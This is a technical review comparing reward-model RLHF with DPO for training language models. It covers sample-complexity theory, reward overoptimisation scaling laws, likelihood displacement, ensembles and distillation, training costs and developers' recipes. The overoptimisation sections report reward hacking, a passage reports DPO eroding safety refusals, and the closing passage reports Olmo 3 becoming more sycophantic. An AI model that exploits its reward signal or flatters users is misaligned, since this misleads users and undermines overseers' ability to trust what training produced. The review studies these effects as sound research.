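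Shi and colleagues apply this to a task in which a response has two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of the d features, but the policy's weights for that token must also include the value of what is likely to follow, which depends on all d. The policy therefore has d weights to learn, although the reward is simple. The reward model's error is then at most of order (k log d)/n, and DPO's is at least of order d/n.

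With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69. Ignoring constants, the reward model needs about one-fourteenth as many labels as DPO for the same error. With a million pairs, the error would be about 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO.

The result is weaker than these figures suggest. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², which here means a million pairs or more. Real models have more features: 1,280 for GPT-2 Large and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, according to Liu and colleagues. The thresholds would then be about 1.6 million and 17 million pairs respectively, far more than the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues used. DPO may still do worse below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

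Reaching the reward model's low error is also impractical, because it requires trying all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten features out of 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Shi and colleagues prove only that this method's error is at most of order √(k log d/n), or about 0.008 with a million pairs. That bound is larger than DPO's lower bound, which is 0.001 with a million pairs, and it remains larger for any n above the threshold, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. Yao and colleagues prove the faster rate for this method, but only under an extra condition on the data.

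The theorem's guarantee about the policies themselves covers a narrow range of dataset sizes. With the impractical search, and again ignoring constants, the bounds favour RLHF from about 1 million to about 14 million pairs. Above that, they favour neither route.

The advantage is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from Yao and colleagues that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of a language model's features. For GPT-2 Large, that would be 54 to 96 features, which would reduce the number of labels the reward model needs by a factor of only two to three.

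The researchers also built the task to produce the gap. They chose the features so that the future value would involve all d of them, gave both learners the correct weights for the second token, and used only labelled responses whose second token repeats the first. The proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens. If the policy chooses whole responses at once instead of token by token, with probabilities based on the same features as the reward, the policy and the reward model have the same weights to learn and the gap disappears.

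The lower bound also assumes that all of the policy's first-token weights are unknown. If a learner could calculate the future value and subtract it, only the k reward weights would remain unknown. But in general, calculating the future value requires solving the reinforcement learning problem that DPO was designed to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues, whose DDO-RM method builds on this theory, call its constructions "deliberately stylized". They rely only on the weaker claim that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. The two-token task is good evidence for this claim because it shows how a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

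### When the reward and the policy differ in size

An earlier comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), lets the reward and the policy have different numbers of features, d_R and d_P. The reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its own features. The paper measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the maximum, without subtracting a KL penalty.

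The error from limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. On both routes, the KL penalty adds an error that grows with β. If the developer sets β for DPO to about √(d_P/n), DPO's error from limited data becomes √(d_P/n), which differs from RLHF's only in the number of features. With a million pairs (n), 100 reward features (d_R) and 10,000 policy features (d_P), the errors are of order 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

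If β stays fixed, DPO's error from limited data shrinks faster than RLHF's as labels accumulate. With β at 0.1 and the same numbers of features, the two errors are equal at 100 million pairs, and DPO's is smaller beyond that.

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then has an extra error that no amount of data removes. DPO has one too, but a developer can reduce it by lowering β, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a limited reward model. However, lowering β also raises DPO's error from limited data.

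These bounds give the reward model an advantage when it has fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues' two-token result extends this advantage to a case where both have the same number of features and differ only in how many of them matter.

### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block of layers and the layer that produces the score.

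RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited. Online DPO won when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. When neither was limited, RLHF came to outperform online DPO as the researchers multiplied the rewards by larger factors, from 0.4 to 4. They had predicted this because they had proved that online DPO may follow the RLHF objective less closely when rewards are large.

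The test with a limited policy is the fairest of these comparisons because both methods used fresh samples and the true reward, so the difference in results came from how they turned that reward into updates. Online DPO won the test with a limited reward model, but it still learned from the true reward, while RLHF had only a poor learned approximation. That result therefore offers little guidance to a developer with a fixed set of human labels. The RLHF runs also didn't use PPO. For stability, the researchers instead trained the policy to make the gaps between its implicit rewards match the gaps between the reward model's scores.

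To test the effect of scarce labels, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, starting from the same supervised model. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models outperformed the implicit rewards, whether the labels marked the better response or the safer one. This fits the theory but doesn't test the proposed mechanism. The reward models were trained in the ordinary way, with nothing to make them rely on a few features, and the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards could produce the same pattern. Shi and colleagues also did little tuning.

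### Can the theory explain the earlier experiments?

Shi and colleagues use their cases to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. They think PPO beat DPO on Xu and colleagues' programming problems because the tests supplied a perfect reward. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model, which was built on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data.

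The explanation for the film review results is incomplete because DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward, which is impossible under the theory if optimisation is exact. The programming results could have other causes, including PPO's fresher samples and different update.

The four cases can explain almost any result after the fact, since a win for PPO can be attributed to a limited policy and a win for DPO to a limited reward model. Nobody knows the true reward for ordinary conversation, so researchers can't check directly which networks can represent it. They can instead vary the size of each network separately while keeping the labels fixed. In theory, shrinking the policy should tend to favour RLHF, and shrinking the reward model should tend to favour DPO. In Swamy and colleagues' partial test on summaries, shrinking the reward model did little harm, so its size doesn't seem to have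 been the main limit there.

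## Whether a separate reward model adds exploitable errors or helps contain them

A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors. Critics of using a separate reward model say that it gives the policy one more flawed measure to exploit. Defenders reply that every method must generalise from a limited set of comparisons and will misjudge some responses, and that developers can find and limit these errors more easily in a separate network.

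Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In RLHF the result is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. The 2017 Pong policies that learned to rally forever were an early case.

### Replacing people with a "gold" model

Finding when quality starts to fall requires measuring it many times during training, which is too expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling,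 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct. Of 100 answers, the one it scored highest was about a tornado. That answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single prompts are erratic, and the top answer of 30,000, about a pothole, scored well with both models, but averages over many prompts follow smoother curves.

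Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here α controls how quickly quality improves at first, and β controls how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Both constants depend on the method and can vary with the proxy.

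The gain peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero, with d being the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 148 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
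| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

If a more robust proxy halved β, the peak gain would double, but reaching it would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-n sampling with a good reward model may therefore never reach its peak in practice. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

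For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90, at a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 0.55 at a divergence of 80 and disappears at about 148. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement.

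### What moves the peak

Random errors alone wouldn't make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind explain most of the β term.

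Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, which training four times on the same labels did not. When optimised against the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and both peaked at about the same divergence.

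A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved along the curve, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. This protection is weaker than one might expect from Song and colleagues' coverage theory, though the result may depend on the PPO settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much retraining the reward model on new samples might help. If k rounds split the total distance d equally, and α and β stay the same in every round, the gain increases by β × d × log k. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 1.52. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large k.

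The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is itself a reward model. The proxies may share some of its mistakes, and the set-up leaves out cases where labellers choose a response that only looks good.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained summarisation policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven penalty strengths for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones, and used the win rates in place of gold scores.

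With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest policy began to decline almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy, and its largest policy showed little or no decline. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the similar shape doesn't show that the causes are the same.

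DPO has no second stage in which policy optimisation can exploit a reward model's errors. But a DPO-trained policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is also an error in the policy's probabilities. With a penalty strength of 0.5, an implicit reward that is 2 points too high makes a response about 55 times as probable as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one. A policy that perfectly optimised an explicit reward with the same error would have the same distortion in its probabilities.

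Rafailov and colleagues found that direct methods extrapolated badly from some features, including length. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in the smaller models. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

### When training makes the preferred response less likely

Direct losses also have their own failure mode. As Lambert noted, DPO training often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, but sometimes it shifts to responses that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

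In one set of experiments, several models were trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token also has a list. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose each list has two entries and the text's list is (1, 2). If the tokens' lists stay fixed, training on this pair moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", which is (−1, 2). One full step changes the text's list to (0, 4).

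| Token | Its list | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 94% | 50% |
| Never | (3, −1) | 1 | −4 | 5% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2% | 50% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 3 to 8, so the DPO loss has fallen. But both words are negative answers, so subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction happens to favour "Yes".

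For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal lists over all the tokens of a response. Call the totals s(w) for the preferred response and s(l) for the rejected one. Their similarity measure is

s(w) · s(l) − s(w) · s(w)

Training on the 512 pairs with the highest values made the preferred responses less probable, while training on the 512 pairs with the lowest values made them more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was a poor predictor of this change.

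The effect can undo safety training. The researchers took a set of unsafe prompts, most of which Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused, sampled two responses to each from the model, and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Drawing the pairs from the starting policy therefore doesn't prevent the problem.

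Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce good responses, also kept the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less. Developers can therefore limit this error without a reward model.

PPO should be less vulnerable, because if the policy began to comply with unsafe requests during training, the reward model would score those responses. This helps only if the reward model has learned to score them below refusals. The study didn't compare DPO with PPO.

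A fall in the probability of the preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. The reference policy has usually been trained on those responses already, so almost any change to the policy makes them less probable on average. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates improved at first as the preferred responses became less probable, and fell only later.

### Testing a reward model before using it

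A developer can check a separate reward model for errors before training any policy on it. The simplest test is how well it predicts labels it hasn't trained on. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on this test withstood best-of-n sampling equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. For direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a useful guide to win rates among policies of the same size.

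A learned reward can be accurate on familiar data and still be badly wrong elsewhere. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to examine rewards learned from images of simple games. One learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment but computed something different. In a changed environment, it would have led a policy to an object that destroyed the goal.

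A more demanding test is to freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the original policy had more training between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward performed worse. The labelled clips came mostly from good behaviour, so the reward model probably had too little information about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy.

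McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the policy that trained alongside it, the method has at most learned a policy. This weakens the claim that one reward model can serve many policies. This is probably less of a problem for language models, since new policies usually start from a supervised model that already writes sensible text.

More encouraging results come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which used feedback to correct flawed reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the correction.

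### Ensembles and deliberate pessimism

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. The models often agree on familiar responses but make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones. If one model in five scores a bad response at 5 and the others score it at 0, the average is 1 and the minimum is 0, so training rewards the policy much less for that response.

McKinney and colleagues tested learned reward models in a small world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. Single reward models sometimes gave high scores to parts of the outer room that the original policy had rarely visited, so some new policies earned almost no true reward. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Ensembles of reward models are less effective on language. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues concluded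 that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Another approach is to make a single reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to responses whose quality the data leaves uncertain. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimise

average score of its own best-of-n choices − average score of reference responses + a constant × loss on the preference pairs

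The first two terms lower the scores of whatever the reward model currently favours. The last term keeps the scores consistent with people's choices, so a response can still score highly if those choices support it.

On Reddit summaries, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO also worked well with this reward and no KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the original data, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But the proof covers only policies that produce the kinds of response found in the data, so pessimism doesn't make up for missing labels.

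### Distilling the scores into a direct method

A reward model can limit errors even when the policy trains offline. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train an explicit reward model r first and then fit the policy's implicit reward r̂ to its scores:

loss = [(r(A) − r(B)) − (r̂(A) − r̂(B))]²

With distillation, if the reward model scores A 1 point above B, training stops widening the gap in the policy's implicit reward once it reaches 1. DPO on a single label would keep widening that gap without limit, the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned about. Distillation needs no sampling during training, and the pairs don't need human labels.

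To test this, the team built sets of 30,000 summary pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. A separate "oracle" reward model supplied the labels and measured the final quality. When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling from five reward models generally worked best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model worked best.

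The researchers knew about the length bias and built the ensemble to counter it by training each of the five models on data with a different preference for length. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no benefit. Developers can't usually design an ensemble around a bias they haven't noticed.

The gains were small on ordinary data. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the ensemble version beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble version won by 49.7% to 46.9%, and the version with one reward model tied. The best argument for the explicit model is a control in which adding a similar pessimistic penalty to plain DPO, with no reward model, gave no advantage over distillation.

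### Accurate scores that are too close together

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that ranks responses perfectly. PPO and similar algorithms learn from differences between the scores of the policy's own responses, so learning is slow when those scores are nearly equal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over responses sampled from the policy. In the earlier three-response example, the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have a variance of 0.61. Suppose another reward model gives the same responses 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and gives −1 only to a response that the policy almost never writes. It still ranks the three responses correctly, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

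The researchers prove that the time needed to improve the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Other things being equal, the minimum time in this example would be about 22 times as long.

The idea was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong existing reward model standing in for the true reward. All scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
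| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true order, with scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues' robots sometimes learned better from a learned reward than from the true one.

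With longer training, gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and true quality sometimes fell. Variance affects how quickly a policy learns, while accuracy affects how long the learning remains useful. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, though these figures come from only a few reward models.

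The results also show a limit to testing a reward model in isolation. The model trained only on the dataset's responses looked good on that dataset but was among the least accurate on the policy's own responses, and Razin and colleagues found that such models tend to cause reward hacking. Which of four public reward models worked best also depended on the policy being trained. A developer therefore has to test a reward model on responses from the policy it will be used to train.

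Low variance in the reward model's scores is a problem for methods that use the size of the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only their order, and a perfectly accurate reward model is provably always optimal for it. Online DPO also labels its pairs by order alone, so moving the scores closer together without changing their order wouldn't change its training data.

### How much improvement the labels can support

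Dropping the reward model can't remove errors that come from having too few labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how far any policy can improve by learning from M comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 7.6, where the gain is at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that maximum by only 14%. The proof holds however the policy depends on the comparisons, so the limit applies to both DPO and PPO.

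The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models generalise, so the example's numbers are not a guide to actual training. The general pattern still appeared in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

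Direct methods also overoptimise, contrary to the critics' stronger claim, and there is little sign that they do so less than methods with a separate reward model. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the policies trained with a separate reward model reached higher peak performance than those trained offline, though fresh samples may explain most of the difference.

The case for a separate reward model is stronger than the case against it, but it depends on how developers use the model. A reward model that is trained once and optimised hard is easy to exploit. Pessimism and distillation help, most clearly when the data has a known bias. Direct methods have some comparable protections. Xu and colleagues compared PPO on their pessimistic reward with DPO and with RPO and χPO, two direct methods designed to resist overoptimisation. On summaries, PPO with the pessimistic reward generally did as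 well or better. This result, from one dataset, modestly supports keeping the reward model, but a carefully regularised direct method remains a reasonable alternative.

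## What each route costs, and what developers choose

If a carefully regularised direct method comes close to PPO in quality, developers may choose between them based on the resources each requires. PPO with a reward model needs more memory, time and tuning than offline DPO. The difference in resources depends on the version of reinforcement learning and on whether the developer has to buy new human labels.

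### Models in memory

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the value model. DPO keeps two and trains only the policy. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter needs about 2 bytes.

The table applies these figures to models with 13 billion parameters each. It leaves out working memory, which depends on how long the responses are and how many the system handles at once.

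| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 468 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 260 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 234 GB |
| DPO with stored reference values | Policy | None | 208 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 208 GB |

PPO therefore needs twice as much memory as DPO, or at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of three. Calculating the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance reduces DPO's peak memory by 11% in this example, where the whole policy is trained. Lambert says it halves peak memory, which is right for the weights alone. SimPO makes the same saving by having no reference policy, as the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

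Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) are reinforcement learning methods that replace the value model's estimates with an average score over several responses. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the best response gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides these values by the spread of the scores. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from each response's score, which gives +1 and −0.33, or 4/3 times the GRPO values before that division.

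Both methods still need a judge. But if a program checks the answers and the developer drops the KL penalty, the policy is the only model left, and reinforcement learning needs no more memory than the form of DPO that uses the least. It still has to generate text, though, and often keeps a second copy of the policy's weights to do so.

Groups can also waste computation. If all four responses get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This happens to 12.5% of groups of four when the policy solves a problem half the time, and to 81% when its success rate is 95% or 5%.

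*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason GRPO did badly in one of its competition maths experiments. With 500 training problems, GRPO reached 70% accuracy and DPO 74%. With 7,500, GRPO fell to 48% while DPO rose to 78%.

### Time, tuning and stale labels

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for training a 13-billion-parameter policy on about 61,000 prompts. One PPO run took 60 hours, and generating responses took more than 95% of that time. Generating 512 responses at once instead of 64 cut the run to 12 hours. But the policy then learned from responses from slightly older versions of itself, and its average score over 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four responses per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, raised the score to 61.4, but the run took 32 hours.

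DPO generates no responses during training. In this set-up it made three passes over the same number of pairs, so it processed about 365,000 responses, six times as many as PPO. DPO is still much quicker, because a network can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel but has to generate a new one token by token. Ivison and colleagues didn't measure how much computing the two methods used. Raheja and Pochhi put PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of the direct methods.

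Reinforcement learning can cost far more than DPO when a developer keeps it running. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with H100 GPUs priced at $2 an hour. A DPO run took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or about $2,300. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which cost about $226,000. This doesn't show what PPO with a reward model would cost, because the policy was writing long chains of reasoning, mostly about problems with checkable answers, and longer training kept improving it.

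PPO also takes more tuning. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates, then settled on values that other researchers had published. For PPO, they tried four strengths of KL penalty and also varied the batch size and the number of samples per update, updates per batch and passes over the prompts. More than one pass sometimes made training collapse. The five open implementations of PPO they compared differed on seven of eight design choices. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes PPO as sensitive to its settings and DPO as more stable but less robust to noisy labels.

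Preference labels go out of date on both routes as the policy changes, and replacing human labels can cost more than the computing. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at $500,000, more than twice the cost of Olmo's extra 21 days. Where human labels are necessary, a method that needs fewer of them may be cheaper even if it uses several times as much computing.

### How much the extra cost buys

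Ivison and colleagues also measured how much each part of the process contributed. They started from Tülu 2, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They then compared DPO with PPO on five of these, using the same labels for both. The table shows one path through their results. The score is again the average over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

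| Training | Average score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | – |
| DPO on votes from Stack Exchange | 56.7 | −0.1 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.3 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with extra maths and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

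Better data therefore improved results more than twice as much as PPO and the larger reward model combined. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, which rated each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. These labels mattered more than the quality of the responses.

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across the five datasets. It did better by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. The overall difference is statistically significant, but half a point on a single dataset may be noise, because the same PPO set-up scored 61.7 in the timing experiment's 60-hour run and 62.2 in the main comparison. The 12-hour run scored 61.1, barely above DPO's 61.0. On this evidence, a developer who shortens PPO's running time could lose most of its advantage over DPO.

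Raheja and Pochhi summarise the study as showing an 8% improvement from data and 2.5% from PPO. Those figures are the largest gains in different categories (instruction following and truthfulness for data, maths for PPO), so they aren't a fair comparison of the two contributions.

The larger reward model was much better at choosing among existing responses. When it picked the best of 16, the average score rose by 10.3 points over the supervised model, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. The policy trained with PPO gained little from this advantage, except in maths, where accuracy on school-level problems rose from 53% to 58%. When the policy trained on prompts from that benchmark's training set, accuracy reached 62%. Counted the same way as in the memory table, training the 70-billion-parameter reward model takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the PPO run with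 13-billion-parameter models. Ivison and colleagues recommend the larger reward model for the best results, but note that the smaller one does almost as well.

In a repeat of part of the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, DPO scored 64.1. PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding the maths and coding prompts lowered that last score to 58.9, mostly because reasoning performance fell sharply.

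### Comparisons since 2024

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on one family of models, Qwen 2.5, with shared code and data. The table gives accuracy on school-level maths problems. SGRPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
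| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 58.0% | Not tested |

SimPO went from worst to best as the model grew. Li concludes that rankings from small models can't be trusted at larger sizes, a reasonable warning about most experiments on DPO and PPO. But the study included no online runs on the larger model, so it doesn't show whether online training's 9-point lead over DPO would hold at that size. The lead didn't carry over to harder problems either. On competition maths, five methods applied to the smaller model scored within 0.54 points of one another.

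Li also tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. At this size, switching from offline to online training made far more difference than changing the direct loss.

Li's study doesn't settle whether a reward model is worth the resources it takes. The training problems had known answers, so human preferences played no part. Reinforcement learning also used two GPUs per run, while the other methods used one. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* also used maths problems. The evidence lacks a comparison in which both routes get the same human labels and the same amount of computing, on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

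### What developers do

Several developers publish enough about their models to show where preference data enters training. *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares many of their post-training recipes. Lambert and Timbers both worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI.

Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) using preference data for both a reward model and DPO. In each of six rounds, Meta used the reward model to select the best of several responses to each prompt, trained the policy on those responses with supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. The reward model was used only to filter data, and Meta did no online reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, many leading models are trained with DPO despite its slightly worse results because it is simple, which lets developers test changes to the data quickly.

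The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 introduced a simpler order, which Olmo 3 kept: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs whose winner was picked by a simple rule, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations. Most of these labels needed neither a human judge nor a trained reward model. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* attributes the choice of DPO to its low cost, stability and ease of repeated experiments. Ettinger and colleagues add that DPO improved reasoning beyond what supervised training could achieve and prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

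As a side effect of the cheap labels, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the rule-based pairs.

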